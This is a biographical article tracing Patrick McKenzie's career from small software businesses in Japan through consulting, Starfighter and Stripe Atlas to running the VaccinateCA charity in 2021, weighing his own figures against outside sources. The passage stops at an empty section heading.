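# Patrick McKenzie (patio11): a professional biography, from Japan to Stripe, VaccinateCA and Bits about Money

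## Japan, the small software companies and the blog, to 2016

Patrick McKenzie is an American programmer, entrepreneur and writer who spent twenty years in Japan and now lives in Chicago. He founded several small software companies, worked for the payments company Stripe, ran a volunteer project that located Covid-19 vaccine doses in 2021, and writes about how banks and payment systems work. Many programmers know him as patio11. McKenzie says that a childhood friend from Puerto Rico disliked the hard "k" in Patrick, that they settled on "Patio", and that he added his favourite number when he joined the online service CompuServe in about 1996.

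Most of the evidence for McKenzie's early career comes from his own blog. He published an unusual number of sales figures there and wrote candidly about failure, but outsiders can confirm only a few of the numbers.

### From Chicago to Ogaki

McKenzie grew up in Chicago where, by his account, he knew nobody in software and assumed that the only jobs open to him were safe ones at big, boring companies. He moved to Japan straight after college. He told the podcast host Perell in *Patrick McKenzie* that he had been there for two and a half years when he started blogging in 2006, which puts his arrival at about the beginning of 2004. He settled in Ogaki, a small city in central Japan, and stayed for ten years.

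According to his biography page, McKenzie spent six years at Japanese companies. That description is probably loose, because McKenzie (2016), in *Kalzumeus Software Year In Review 2016*, summed up his earlier experience as "government and Japanese megacorps", and McKenzie (2014), in *Kalzumeus Software Year in Review 2013*, called himself a former classroom teacher. (Kalzumeus is the name of both his company and his blog.) He left his last Japanese employer on 1 April 2010, so the six years seem to include all his employment there.

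By the end he was a salaryman, a full-time employee of a Japanese company. Salarymen typically work long hours and stay for a whole career. He wrote large business web applications in Java. In *Bingo Card Creator Year 2008 in Review* (2008), McKenzie mentioned leaving work at 10 PM with a two-hour commute ahead of him. *Building an Empire with a Single Brick* (2023), a profile by Bench, the company that did his bookkeeping, describes him working 19-hour days for six months at a time. He finished at two in the morning, after the last train, slept in a hotel and got up at seven to start again.

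### Bingo Card Creator

McKenzie found his way out through an online discussion board on the business of software, hosted by Joel Spolsky, a programmer with a popular blog. A couple of dozen people there were building small programs and comparing notes. McKenzie read it obsessively and concluded that he could run a bootstrapped company, one funded only by its founder and its own sales. In the summer of 2006 he began selling Bingo Card Creator, which let teachers print custom bingo cards for their classes. He accepted that it was only a slight exaggeration to call the program barely more than a beginner's exercise with a random number generator attached.

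Taking payment was harder than writing the program. The shareware payment processor kept 11% of sales, and faxing it a signed contract from Japan cost more than a quarter of his small starting budget. He lived cheaply in Ogaki, on about $2,000 a month, including $400 in rent. According to *Stats in Pretty Pictures* (McKenzie, 2007), the program brought in $6,333 in its first year and made a profit of $4,613.

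McKenzie built the business around teachers' searches for class activities on a particular subject or for an occasion like Halloween, because they rarely searched for bingo software itself. He paid freelancers to write sets of bingo cards on hundreds of narrow topics and gave each set a page on his website. Someone searching for cheese bingo, as 52 people did in 2008, would find the cards through Google and see an offer to try the program that made them. The freelance writing cost about $1,000 that year. Advertising on Google cost $5,850, more than half of all his expenses.

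McKenzie (2009) reported in *Bingo Card Creator Year in Review 2009* that his website received 546,000 visits that year, 48% from Google's search results and 20% from its adverts. Those visits led to 56,000 downloads of the trial version and 17,000 sign-ups for a new version that ran in a web browser. Each additional trial bought through advertising cost him about 24 cents. About 2.33% of people who tried the online version bought it, compared with 1.17% for the downloadable version. If people who clicked on adverts bought as readily as everyone else, an online sale took around 43 trials and cost roughly $10 in advertising, while a sale of the downloadable version cost about $20. He had just raised the price from $24.95 to $29.95. The downloadable version also generated ten times as much support work per customer, and he soon let it fade.

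He was a keen user of A/B tests, which show visitors one of two versions of a web page at random and count which version leads to more purchases. In 2009 he published his own tool for running them, A/Bingo. His results were uneven. In 2011 he tested card payments through Stripe, then new, against PayPal and Google Checkout, expecting a large gain. He reported no evidence of any, and wondered whether his buttons were just ugly (McKenzie, 2011, *Bingo Card Creator etc Year in Review 2011*). He tried again in 2012 with a redesigned site. That year, the share of online trials that ended in a purchase rose from 1.8% to 2.4%, and revenue rose by 40% (McKenzie, 2012, *Bingo Card Creator and Other Stuff Year in Review 2012*). Trials grew by only about 5%, so nearly all of the extra revenue came from the higher rate of purchase.

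| Year | Copies sold | Revenue after refunds | Profit | Hours he worked on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 406 | about $10,500 (before refunds) | about $6,200 | about 100 |
| 2008 | 815 | $20,707 | about $10,700 | no estimate |
| 2009 | 1,049 | $31,156 | $18,526 | 125–150 |
| 2010 | 1,422 | $42,590 | $25,905 | 105–130 |
| 2011 | 1,539 | $45,480 | $22,920 | about 32 |
| 2012 | 2,254 | $64,792 | $38,598 | about 32 |
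| 2013 | 1,734 | $50,156 | about $23,000 | about 20 |
| 2014 | 1,128 | $33,319 | about $20,000 | under 5 |

These are the figures as he first published them, starting with *Year 2007 Stats and Year 2008 Goals* (McKenzie, 2008). The hours for 2007, 2009 and 2010 are rough because they come from dividing profit by his guess at his hourly earnings. He warned readers every year that he was a bad bookkeeper, and he later reported lower profits for 2008 ($8,823, in the next year's review) and 2009 ($16,370). Sales over the eight years total about $300,000, and the business had come to take very little work.

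According to Bench, McKenzie decided to leave his job when he woke in his hotel room one morning and saw that the program had earned more during his five hours of sleep than he had earned in the previous 19 hours at work, overtime included. His resignation took effect on 1 April 2010, and in *Bingo Card Creator etc Year in Review 2010*, McKenzie (2010) called it the best decision he had ever made. His finances were tighter than the story suggests. Profit in 2009 averaged about $1,500 a month, less than the $2,000 he says his life in Ogaki cost, although sales had climbed after the online version appeared that summer. In his first months of independence, he earned more from consulting than from Bingo Card Creator.

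After 2012 McKenzie let Bingo Card Creator decline. Visits fell by about a third in 2014 alone, and he did not try to find out why. He reasoned that a five-minute phone call to a customer of his newer business could bring in $2,400 a year, about what Bingo Card Creator made in a month. He sold the program in 2015 through a broker, Thomas Smale, who later appeared on his podcast (*Selling Online Businesses With Thomas Smale*, 2016). In a testimonial on the brokerage's website (FE International, *Patrick McKenzie*), McKenzie says he sold two businesses through the firm.

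### Appointment Reminder

The newer business was Appointment Reminder, which he launched in December 2010. He was excited about Twilio, a company that lets programs place phone calls and send text messages, and wanted a product he could build with it and sell. Appointment Reminder called, texted or emailed the clients of lawyers, accountants, doctors and tradesmen to remind them of appointments. For some of these firms, a forgotten appointment is expensive. A heating company that sends three men to replace a heater and finds nobody at home can lose a job worth $2,000 or more.

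McKenzie sold Appointment Reminder as software as a service (SaaS), meaning that customers used it over the internet and paid by subscription, rather than once, as they did for his bingo software. Its first customer had paid $29 a month since January 2011, for a total of $1,334 by the end of 2014, without McKenzie having to make another sale.

McKenzie kept the figures private for four years, partly because he thought he might want investors and partly, he admitted, because they disappointed him. He published them in *Kalzumeus Software Year in Review 2014* (McKenzie, 2014). The public plans had 142 accounts: 106 at $29 a month, 31 at $79 and 5 at $199. Together these come to $6,518 a month, in line with the $6,500 of monthly income he reported. Larger customers, including well-known hospitals, negotiated their own contracts. He said only that these contracts and one small consulting job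 had brought in between $50,000 and $100,000 that year.

In 2010 he would have guessed that the business would be making $500,000 a year by then. Cancellations explained part of the shortfall. About 7% of accounts on the cheapest plan stopped paying each month, a rate that leaves about 42 of every 100 customers after a year. He considered 3% a reasonable target for this sort of product. He thought the bigger problem was that too few new customers signed up, and he blamed himself for that.

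Because he had medical customers, McKenzie had to comply with HIPAA, the American law that protects the privacy of health information, including messages reminding people of doctor's appointments. He spent part of 2013 improving his compliance, formed a separate company for the product and bought professional insurance. When a gang of fraudsters used the service to call a phone-sex line in the Caribbean, he spent two frantic hours checking whether they had reached any patient data, which he would have had to report, and found that they had not.

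Boredom with Appointment Reminder wore McKenzie down. In 2010 the founder of another software company had warned him against a business whose problem he did not care about, and McKenzie had replied that the problem was dull but the business was good. Four years later he called it "one long bloody slog". He had enjoyed learning how to sell software with the bingo program, but Appointment Reminder needed the same work again. He avoided it, sometimes by playing video games or leaving his email unopened for days, including messages from customers. By December 2014 he had ruled out taking investment because it would commit him to another five years.

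### Consulting and "charge more"

He neglected Appointment Reminder partly because other companies kept offering him consulting work. At Christmas 2009 Thomas Ptacek, of the security firm Matasano, suggested that people would pay for what McKenzie had learned about selling software. McKenzie took three projects in 2010, for about $45,000, and by 2012 he was billing about $140,000 a year for roughly ten weeks of work. His clients included Spolsky's company, Fog Creek, and the web-hosting firm WPEngine. He tested pages, rewrote emails and changed prices for them, as he had for his bingo software.

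According to Bench, McKenzie began by charging $100 an hour and ended at $30,000 a week. As he raised his rates, he found that he could get about as much work as he wanted at his original rate, double it or five times it.

If a week of McKenzie's work had raised a company's sales by 1%, the gain would have been worth about $450 a year to Bingo Card Creator in 2011. The same skill and hours would have been worth $100,000 a year to a software company with $10 million in annual sales, which was at the lower end of his usual clients. That company would still have come out well ahead after paying him $30,000 for the week. Engineers tend to set prices based on what they would be willing to pay, or what an hour of their time seems to deserve. McKenzie advised them to "charge more", and has repeated that advice ever since.

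The argument depends on the 1% being real. McKenzie says that his clients were happy and that he made them millions of dollars, but confidentiality agreements cover most of the results. The fees are better evidence, because established companies paid them and some hired him again.

His consulting income was unstable despite his high rates. In early 2013 he turned away work because he expected a very large contract with one software company, but the contract never came. In May he announced on a conference slide that he was quitting consulting, just as tax bills for his best year fell due in two countries. He ended up with a high five-figure debt at credit-card interest rates, and then fell seriously ill. He had planned to replace the consulting with courses. In December 2013 he took advance orders for one on turning website visitors into customers, with delivery due the following month, but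 he didn't finish it until 2016, when another consultant helped him.

### The blog

McKenzie told Perell that he started the blog mainly to keep his written English from decaying in a job where he seldom used it. About sixty people read it on the first day, most of them probably from Spolsky's forum. The blog stood out because McKenzie published what he sold, what he spent and what went wrong, at first monthly and then in a long review each December. He did this because other small software companies had done the same and he had learned from them. By the time he wrote *Happy Birthday Bingo Card Creator* (McKenzie, 2007), three people had told him that he had inspired them to start something. When he left his job in 2010, Warner introduced him in the interview *How A Japanese Salaryman Became An Entrepreneur* as a man whose rising income a crowd on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers,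 had been following.

His most viewed post also began on Hacker News. In June 2010 another programmer complained in a blog post that a website had rejected his name as invalid, and Hacker News readers discussed the subject. McKenzie, whose surname caused problems in Japanese computer systems about once a week, began a comment listing ways software gets names wrong. He moved the list to his blog when it reached 25 items, titling it "Falsehoods Programmers Believe About Names". He told Perell years later that people still brought it up on Twitter more than ten times a week, and that academics cited it more often than he thought it deserved.

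The essay McKenzie values most is "Salary Negotiation: Make More Money, Be More Valued", from January 2012. It makes the "charge more" case to employees, arguing that negotiating is normal and worthwhile and explaining when and how to do it. A University of Notre Dame reading list, Ethics at Work's *Salary Negotiation*, recommends it to computer science students. On his homepage, McKenzie credits it with more than $15 million in raises.

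McKenzie got that total from emails that readers sent him after winning a raise. In the recording *How to negotiate your salary package*, he says he kept the emails in a folder and added up the amounts in a spreadsheet, until the sum reached the low eight figures and the spreadsheet became a source of stress. In 2019 he put the figure at about $7 million a year, from "a few hundred folks". If that means 300 people, the average raise was around $23,000, which is high but believable for programmers.

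He calls the $7 million a lower bound because most readers never write to him. If the emails he receives are accurate, it is a lower bound on the raises readers won. It could be too high or too low as an estimate of the essay's effect, since some of those readers would have negotiated anyway and people whose negotiations failed have little reason to email him.

### Starfighter

In March 2015 McKenzie announced Starfighter, a company he founded with Thomas and Erin Ptacek to change how firms hire programmers. He was its chief executive. All three thought ordinary hiring was bad at recognising ability. Starfighter would publish standalone programming games, see who did well at them, and introduce those players to companies that were hiring.

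Its game was Stockfighter, in which players wrote programs to trade on an imaginary stock exchange and tried to subvert the exchange. To give players others to trade with, McKenzie built a simulation full of automated traders. It was detailed enough that insider trading emerged without his planning it, and he made detecting it the final level. Players knew only that one of the 100 automated traders on an exchange was using inside information, and had to work out which.

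Almost 100 people succeeded, and he read every submission. A mathematician identified the culprit with four statistical methods. Somebody else graphed each trader's history in Excel and noticed that number 36 looked different. The solvers included an 18-year-old with no professional experience and a systems administrator who had never held an engineering job. A recruiter reading their CVs might well have passed over both. Their success gives some support to the founders' idea, but it doesn't show that employers would have hired them or paid for the introduction.

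The founders never got far enough to find out. They worked on the game from about February 2015 and released it that December, started on the recruiting business only in January 2016, and by August had decided to close the company. McKenzie said that the game succeeded technically but "the business side of it didn't start humming in time". He declined to say more, out of respect for his co-founders' wishes. The dates suggest at least part of the reason, since the company spent almost a year working before it had any players to introduce to employers.

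Starfighter did not pay McKenzie enough to cover his family's expenses in Tokyo, where he had moved in 2014 and where his rent was about $3,000 a month. He made up the difference by living on the cash from Appointment Reminder's customers and letting the company's credit-card bills go unpaid from month to month. By August 2016 he owed about $120,000, which was accruing roughly $3,000 a month in interest. He described this as spending his ownership of one company to buy a share of another, and said he would still make the same choice.

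McKenzie put Appointment Reminder up for sale in early September and received four offers within two days. He sold it to a buyer who ran a portfolio of similar businesses. The price is confidential, but he compared his gain to the cost of a new house outside Tokyo. He paid most of his creditors in full on the day the money arrived. By then he had started work at Stripe, where he expected to help far more new companies than he could by founding another one.

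## Stripe and Stripe Atlas, from 2016

Stripe sells software that lets businesses accept payments online, bill their customers and move money. By Stripe's count, the businesses using it handled $1.9 trillion in 2025.

McKenzie had been a Stripe customer since 2011. In September 2016 he joined the company to work on Stripe Atlas, a service that founders anywhere can use to set up a US company and the accounts it needs.

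### How Atlas works

Stripe launched Atlas in February 2016 for founders outside the United States. Stripe co-founder John Collison told Fortune (2016) that entrepreneurs in many developing countries had trouble setting up a company and lacked access to banking. In the post announcing his new job, McKenzie described the idea as "simple incorporation as a service" and said that getting a company and a bank account should be about as easy as renting a server. He had set up four companies himself. The most recent had taken more than a hundred pages of documents and six weeks of negotiation with a risk department that was nervous about foreign technology founders. He blamed Bitcoin for the department's nervousness. By his account, Stripe had a test version of Atlas running within 11 weeks of thinking of it.

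A founder today starts with an online form that Stripe says takes less than ten minutes. According to Stripe's *How to start your business*, the founder chooses between a C corporation, the usual form for a company that wants outside investors, and a limited liability company (LLC), which has more flexible ownership and tax rules. The form also asks for a name, a few sentences about the business, an address (which can be a home address), the officers, and how the founders will divide the ownership. Stripe then takes up to one business day to check that it can support the business. It rejects some businesses, including arms dealers and get-rich-quick schemes, and refunds their fee.

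Atlas fills in template documents that Stripe designed with the law firm Cooley. The founder signs them, and Atlas files the formation papers in Delaware, where ambitious new American companies usually incorporate. Most companies are formed within one working day. Delaware requires every company to have a registered agent to receive official notices, and Atlas supplies one. For a corporation, Atlas also issues the founders' shares and files a form that lets them choose to pay tax on those shares at the outset rather than as they earn the right to keep them.

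Atlas next applies for an Employer Identification Number (EIN), the tax number that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) assigns to a business. The founder completes a second form that allows Stripe to phone the IRS to follow up on the application. A founder with a US Social Security number, address and phone number gets the EIN in a day or two. Most founders abroad have no Social Security number, and Stripe estimates their wait at 10 to 25 business days on its page about starting a business, but at 15 to 50 in *How to get a US bank account*. In tax season the wait has been as long as five months, according to Carey, of the Atlas team, in *Stripe Atlas startups in 2025*.

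Founders used to need the EIN before they could charge customers. Since January 2025 they have been able to open a Stripe payment account as soon as the company exists. Atlas copies most of the application from the first form, and the founder adds a US phone number and a personal identity number. Until the EIN arrives, the company can accept only US card payments.

The founder can also apply at once for Stripe Treasury, a business account that Stripe offers through Fifth Third Bank. But according to Stripe's *Payments and banking before receiving your EIN*, the company cannot move its card income into the Treasury account until the EIN arrives. It can send up to $100,000 to an outside bank before then, but most outside banks won't open an account without an EIN. A founder abroad may therefore charge customers for weeks before they can withdraw the money.

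Atlas costs $500, as it did in 2016, including Delaware's fees and the first year of the registered agent. Stripe currently gives $500 back to founders who open a Treasury account within seven days. The agent then costs $100 a year, and a C corporation owes Delaware at least $450 a year in tax and filing fees, even if it has no sales. The total is at least $550 a year, plus an accountant's fee for the federal tax return. Delaware's default calculation often produces a much larger tax bill, and Stripe's *How to pay Delaware franchise tax online* explains how to recalculate it.

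Incorporation has become nearly as easy as renting a server. Banking is the most serious obstacle left, because getting an account still depends heavily on where the founder lives. Early Atlas companies received an account at Silicon Valley Bank, and at one stage Stripe reported that most founders could log in within minutes of signing their documents. Stripe now decides whether each company is eligible for Treasury, based partly on whether the business or its representative meets requirements for a physical presence. According to Stripe's *Treasury*, founders cannot appeal the decision, so those it turns down must apply elsewhere. One alternative is Mercury, which provides accounts for startups. Mercury's *Prohibited countries* lists about 50 countries whose residents the company cannot accept, including Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Ukraine and Vietnam. In 2025 Atlas had its first founders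 from the Central African Republic and Vanuatu, both of which are on Mercury's list.

### Why he took a job

When McKenzie closed Starfighter, he planned to sell Appointment Reminder and start another small software company. Patrick Collison asked him to work on Atlas instead. McKenzie had turned down other job offers and had mixed feelings about this one.

After two years at Stripe, McKenzie said his main reason for joining had been "leverage". He measured his career by the number of software people he had helped, multiplied by how much better off each was because of him. While running his own companies, he had enjoyed advising other founders more than the work that earned his living. Stripe would pay him to give that advice and help it reach far more people. He could also work on it with Y Combinator, a prominent investor in new startups, whereas as a private individual he could only speculate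 about what investors wanted from a pitch.

He had liked having co-founders at Starfighter and wanted colleagues again. He was also glad to hand over the administration. Negotiating contracts, paying suppliers and moving money in time to make rent had taken 10–20% of his working week, and at Stripe that fell to practically nothing. He didn't list money among his reasons, though he had debts and presumably welcomed the salary.

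Joining Stripe meant accepting a boss, as well as planning processes that McKenzie felt significantly reduced his productivity. He sometimes had to choose work that was urgent for Stripe over work he would have found more satisfying. He expected not to launch any more products of his own, and in 2018 he still felt, at least once a month, that he missed running a business.

McKenzie asked Stripe to write into his contract that he could continue criticising Bitcoin in a personal capacity, even though Stripe used and promoted it at the time. He joked that people might see the request as a test of how serious the company was about autonomy, but said he simply wanted to keep criticising Bitcoin. His account implies, but does not state, that Stripe agreed.

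### What he did at Stripe

McKenzie's job at first was to do whatever Atlas needed. The team wanted to offer founders advice but had none, so he shut himself away for a month and wrote a 30,000-word guide, along with the code that put it on the web. The team also wanted a community of founders, and McKenzie recalled in 2020 that he installed the forum software, wrote the login code, sent the invitations and commented on every discussion for months.

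Some of his experiments grew too large for him to run alone. In one, he invited founders applying to Y Combinator to send Stripe their applications first, so that he could help them explain their businesses. He began by reading every application himself, but by 2020 more than 100 employees took part every six months.

Stripe also ran an internal contest to find ways to steal all its money, with bonus points for plans the thief would probably get away with. McKenzie won with a few dozen entries, and Stripe closed whole classes of security holes as a result. He thought it helped to know both what an ordinary small software business looks like and where the financial system is weak. A thief taking money through Stripe has to pose as such a business and exploit those weaknesses.

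He did all this as a senior individual contributor, an experienced employee who does not manage others. Stripe had a career path that let such employees advance without becoming managers. He spent a growing share of his time teaching colleagues to write and explaining how software businesses make money. He also drafted plans for Stripe in Japan, where, he said, accepting payments online had historically required more than a million dollars in capital.

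McKenzie worked from Tokyo, while most of his close colleagues were on the American west coast. In his first year he often accepted meetings at 11 AM Pacific time, which is 4 AM in Tokyo in winter. He eventually blocked out his sleeping hours on the company calendar. By 2018 he was starting meetings at about 7 AM, before going to the Tokyo office, and flying to headquarters about once a quarter.

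Most of the evidence for these projects comes from his own posts. He wrote them as a Stripe employee and ended each with an invitation to apply for a job there. He was candid about the drawbacks of working at Stripe, but he probably wrote less about projects that failed.

### How free advice pays

McKenzie joked that Stripe employed him to tell people to "charge more". Stripe earns a fee on the payments its customers receive, so it earns more when their sales rise, without having to bill them for advice. As a consultant, he had aimed to turn software businesses with $20 million in annual sales into ones with $22 million. If one of them paid Stripe 3% of its sales, the extra $2 million would bring Stripe $60,000 a year for as long as the gain lasted, before it paid the banks and card networks their share.

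A guide costs about the same to write whether ten founders read it or ten thousand. Advice that produced no immediate sales could still earn Stripe money later if it made a founder more likely to choose Stripe for the next company. McKenzie said he could justify his work with a spreadsheet estimating how many founders would listen, how large their businesses were and how much their sales would rise. He didn't publish such a spreadsheet, so his argument explains why Stripe might pay for free advice but not how much Stripe earned from his work.

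### Growing from 650 people to 3,000

McKenzie was roughly Stripe's 650th employee. Four years later the company had almost 3,000, having grown by about 47% a year. At that rate, nearly a third of the staff at any time would have joined within the past 12 months, even if nobody left. The marketing department grew from one person when he interviewed to about 60 in 2020.

Early on, McKenzie could build part of Atlas by himself. By 2020, he thought that much of his value lay in understanding how Stripe worked and getting a large organisation to act. For one product launch, the team had to consult or inform sixty people or groups. In another project, he wrote a series of emails to customers, and a test suggested that they were worth a great deal to Stripe. In his view, writing them was routine, and the hard part was getting the company comfortable with sending them.

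For years McKenzie had published about 250,000 words a year. At Stripe he felt he was writing as much as ever, but more and more of it was for colleagues. He had also stopped taking requests for help from across the company because there were too many, and instead moved to a new team every few quarters to try something out.

His view of ambition changed too. He had long been sceptical of Silicon Valley's talk of changing the world, but by 2018 he regretted some of his jokes about it. He said that if he could start again, he would probably skip his first two businesses, which he had chosen because he knew he could manage them.

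### What became of Atlas, and his part in it

On his website, McKenzie credits Atlas with "tens of percent of all incorporations in Delaware", which is accurate for corporations. Stripe's annual letter for 2025 gives 25%, and Stripe's *Incorporate your startup* also claims one in four new C corporations. Slightly earlier, Carey put the share at one in five, and Collison (2025), in *Atlas Year*, put it at more than 20%.

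The Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report* lists 74,716 new corporations that year, so a share of 20–25% would mean about 15,000 to 19,000 from Atlas. Carey's total of 23,000 Atlas companies is consistent with this because it includes LLCs. That total was only about 7% of the 334,461 businesses formed in Delaware in 2025, of which 235,393 were LLCs. The state's figures make Stripe's percentages plausible but cannot confirm them, since only Stripe knows how many of the corporations came through Atlas.

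Collison pointed out that many Delaware corporations are subsidiaries of large companies, so Atlas's share of startups must be higher than its share of corporations. That share may soon grow by acquisition as well, because Clerky (2026), which also handles legal paperwork for startups, has agreed to join Stripe. Stripe built Atlas for founders abroad, but founders based in the United States now start 56% of Atlas companies. Founders abroad still started about 10,000 in 2025.

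It is hard to say how much of this success is due to McKenzie. Stripe had launched Atlas about seven months before he arrived, and by 2020 he had moved on to other work at Stripe. The number of companies Atlas formed grew by 36% in 2025, well after he had left. He claims only to have been "one of the early team members". The guide and the forum were clearly his work, but he gives no estimate of how many companies exist because of them. He thinks he may at one point have written more than half the words on Stripe's website, and hopes the writing culture he helped build will last longer than those words.

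McKenzie took leave in 2021 to run VaccinateCA. He later announced that he would stop working full-time at Stripe at the end of 2022, but on his website he later wrote that he left in early 2023. The retrospective account is more reliable on when he left, and it fits his description of six years there, counting from September 2016. He remains an adviser to the company.

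## VaccinateCA, 2021

In mid-January 2021, California reported to the federal government that it had used 27% of the Covid-19 vaccine doses it had received, which placed it 49th among the states. On 13 January the governor, Gavin Newsom, made everyone aged 65 and over eligible. According to Giving Compass, the state's website told people they could be vaccinated at community sites, doctor's offices, clinics or pharmacies, but gave no way to find one. People phoned around instead, and McKenzie heard of some who tried 50 or 60 places before finding a dose.

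McKenzie, then working for Stripe in Tokyo, thought one group could make the calls for everybody and publish the answers. In a tweet quoted in Funcheap's *How to Find a COVID-19 Vaccine*, he suggested that someone in California find out which healthcare providers had vaccine and constantly publish the results. "There is no step 3," he added. He offered to pay for the servers.

The tweet is dated 14 January, but it was probably posted on the evening of the 13th, California time. The website's launch text, copied in Marginal Revolution's *California Covid-19 Vaccine Availability* (2021), mentions more than 100 calls on Thursday the 14th.

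### From a chat room to a charity

Karl Yang, who was in Indonesia, saw the tweet, opened a Discord chat server and invited friends from the technology industry. About ten people coordinated the work through the night, and about 70 helped. McKenzie joined, expecting to spend a few minutes explaining how call centres work.

The volunteers did not know whether pharmacists would talk to strangers. At 9:30 a.m. in California, 2:30 a.m. in Tokyo, McKenzie called a Walgreens in San Francisco and asked whether a 65-year-old could get the vaccine. The pharmacist had none and told him to try again in two weeks, but the call showed that the plan would work. Volunteers made about 125 calls that day and found 24 sites with vaccine, roughly one for every five calls.

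These details come from McKenzie's long essay in Works in Progress, *The story of VaccinateCA* (2022), the fullest account of the project. Reporters confirmed its rapid growth at the time. A week after the launch, the San Francisco broadcaster KQED headlined its report *California's Clearest COVID-19 Vaccine Appointment Dashboard Is Run by Volunteers*. Route Fifty's *Tech Companies Mobilize to Schedule Vaccine Appointments, But Often Fall Short* (2021) put the number of volunteers at about 300 after a little over two weeks.

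McKenzie expected the volunteers to tire quickly. The organisers were also paying the bills themselves and had no legal protection if something went wrong. He proposed forming a nonprofit with paid staff and, because there was no better candidate, becoming its chief executive himself. The others all agreed about a week after the launch. He arranged leave from Stripe and flew to San Francisco.

The nonprofit, Call the Shots, Inc., began work on 27 January. Two of the original organisers, Jesse Vincent and Zoelle Egner, joined McKenzie on its board. Vincent ran operations and Egner ran communications. Kim Dietz Vandiver, a former operations executive who had turned up on Discord to volunteer, joined the staff as the group began using a call centre. McKenzie thought the team could probably have done almost all of his work without him, except raising the money.

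The team also overruled him at least once. He wanted to wait two weeks before translating the site because he expected it to be slow. Philip James and a few other volunteers ignored him and had a working version the next morning. Spanish and Chinese pages went up around the end of January.

### From the pharmacist to the map

Simon Willison, an engineer on the project, explained in his *VaccinateCA internal blog* (2021) that an app gave each caller the next place to call and locked it so that nobody else would call at the same time. Some chains played a recorded message saying that the pharmacist had no information about the vaccine, but callers learned to press 4 and ask the pharmacist anyway.

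Volunteers asked pharmacies whether a 65-year-old could get a Covid vaccine there. If so, they asked how to book, and if not, when the pharmacy expected to have doses. They also recorded who was eligible, because pharmacies in the same county often applied different rules. A volunteer named Lachnit told the San Francisco Public Press that she was sometimes very glad the app had a box for other information.

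The caller's answers went into Airtable, an online database that works like a spreadsheet. Every few minutes, a program copied the data into a file that the website used to draw its map. People searching near home could see which places had vaccine, who could get it, how to book and how recently a caller had checked. Other organisations could use the same data without asking permission.

If a pharmacist's answer differed from the official record, VaccinateCA published the pharmacist's answer, since the pharmacist could see the vials and would be giving the injection. The site still made mistakes. Dave Kasten, a volunteer who supervised callers, recalled one in *That time we accidentally created national healthcare infrastructure, with Dave Kasten*, an episode of McKenzie's later podcast, Complex Systems. The Veterans Administration applied a stricter age limit to veterans' carers than to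 veterans, but the site's filters did not show this properly, so some carers called about a vaccine they couldn't have.

McKenzie estimated that a call-centre agent could reach 100 of California's about 6,000 pharmacies a day. Sixty agents could therefore call every pharmacy daily, and the average answer on the map would be half a day old. With 20 agents, a full round of calls would take three days and the average answer would be a day and a half old. His estimate is slightly optimistic, because 100 calls at his own figure of five minutes each take more than eight hours, without a break. But call centres regard even 60 agents as a small contract, so a state government could easily have paid for them.

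VaccinateCA's volunteers made a few hundred calls a day at first. In late January McKenzie persuaded a technology company to lend him part of a call centre in Guadalajara, Mexico, and five agents there brought the daily total to more than 500. At that rate, calling every pharmacy in the state once would take 12 days.

The callers therefore had to choose carefully which places to call. A few days after the launch, they noticed that several Safeway supermarkets in a row had vaccine, guessed that the chain was supplying all its stores, and moved every Safeway to the top of the list. They later found that medium-sized chains often had spare doses because people tried the famous ones first. They stopped calling horse hospitals, though McKenzie thought each was worth one call in case somebody had sent it a box of vaccine by mistake.

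Sometimes a call put doses to use directly. A pharmacist at a Rite Aid in San Bernardino County told a volunteer to book through the county's website. The volunteer, who had used the site often, said it didn't list any Rite Aids. The pharmacist hung up and called the county. Rite Aid's data had never reached the booking system, so all 13 Rite Aids in the county had vaccine but no appointments. The county fixed the problem within about half an hour, and McKenzie estimates that this released more than 500 doses. He hoped to find many more cases like this but did not. He had described the San Bernardino case more briefly within months, on his blog, Kalzumeus (2021).

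### Google

McKenzie thought the project did most of its good through Google. Manish Goregaokar, a VaccinateCA coordinator who worked at Google, found the people responsible for its results for nearby vaccine searches. They compared VaccinateCA's methods and results with those of other sources, and on 2 March Google began using VaccinateCA's data throughout California.

McKenzie quotes a statement from Google, written to help him raise money, in which Google credits VaccinateCA with adding about 5,000 sites to the 127 for which it otherwise had reliable information. Probably only a minority of the 5,000 had doses at the time, since a photograph of McKenzie's whiteboard from late February shows 1,025 Californian sites with vaccine. Even so, Google could now tell people about roughly 40 times as many places as before. VaccinateCA's own website had tens of thousands of visitors on its busiest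 days, far fewer than Google could reach.

### Paying for it

McKenzie began by putting $20,000 of his savings on a prepaid card and posting its details in the group's public chat. He then raised about $1.2 million, as he remembers it, all from people and companies in the technology industry. The charity's tax return, which Siviq reproduces, gives its income as $1.13 million. He spent about half his time on fundraising. One funder put him through a long application and then declined because VaccinateCA would leave no lasting institution, although McKenzie had always planned to close it.

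McKenzie recalls spending about half the money on staff and half on call centres. According to the tax return, staff cost $577,644, or 51%, but the call centre cost only $275,254, or 24%. Other contractors received $121,374. The charity also spent $52,489 on advertising to recruit patients for a Washington University trial of fluvoxamine, an antidepressant, as a treatment for Covid. McKenzie took a salary of $1.

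### The national site and the closure

The group tried its methods in Oregon in early March. It was also outgrowing Airtable, which limits how many rows a database can hold. Willison built a replacement called VIAL, and the callers switched to it on 11 April (Willison, 2021, *Porting VaccinateCA to Django*).

VaccinateCA could not phone every pharmacy in the country, so it looked for others who already had the data. VaccineFinder, a project at Boston Children's Hospital that the federal government had chosen to run its national site, received stock reports from pharmacies. VaccinateCA got access to these reports and shared its own data in return. Volunteers also found the Facebook pages where thousands of county health departments announced clinics, and typed the details into VIAL. Others wrote programs that copied appointments from official websites. One of them, Eli Coustan, ran a similar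 project in Illinois while in middle school. By May, VaccinateCA was tracking more than 75,000 locations.

President Biden announced the federal site, Vaccines.gov, on 4 May. McKenzie says it left out about half of the country's doses. The government had promised some pharmacy chains that it would not publish their stock, and state doses were missing too. He attributes the missing state doses to political rivalry between governors and the president, but admits that this is a theory he heard from a colleague who knew Washington better.

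In the essay, McKenzie says his team held back its own national site, Vaccinate The States, until Biden had finished speaking, to avoid upstaging him. But McKenzie had already announced a test version on his blog on 23 April and invited readers to use it.

By June, most of the people who decide on grants could easily find vaccine, and funders moved money they had promised VaccinateCA to other causes. McKenzie had wanted to continue until the end of August, but he let the staff go at the end of June. Volunteers kept the automated parts running for a few more weeks. On 27 July, VaccinateCA announced the closure in *Vaccinate The States is winding down* (2021). It explained that finding a vaccination site was no longer the critical problem, and did not mention funding. The group sent visitors to Vaccines.gov from August and, as McKenzie records in *Charities I've worked with*, dissolved the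 charity on 3 February 2022.

### How many lives?

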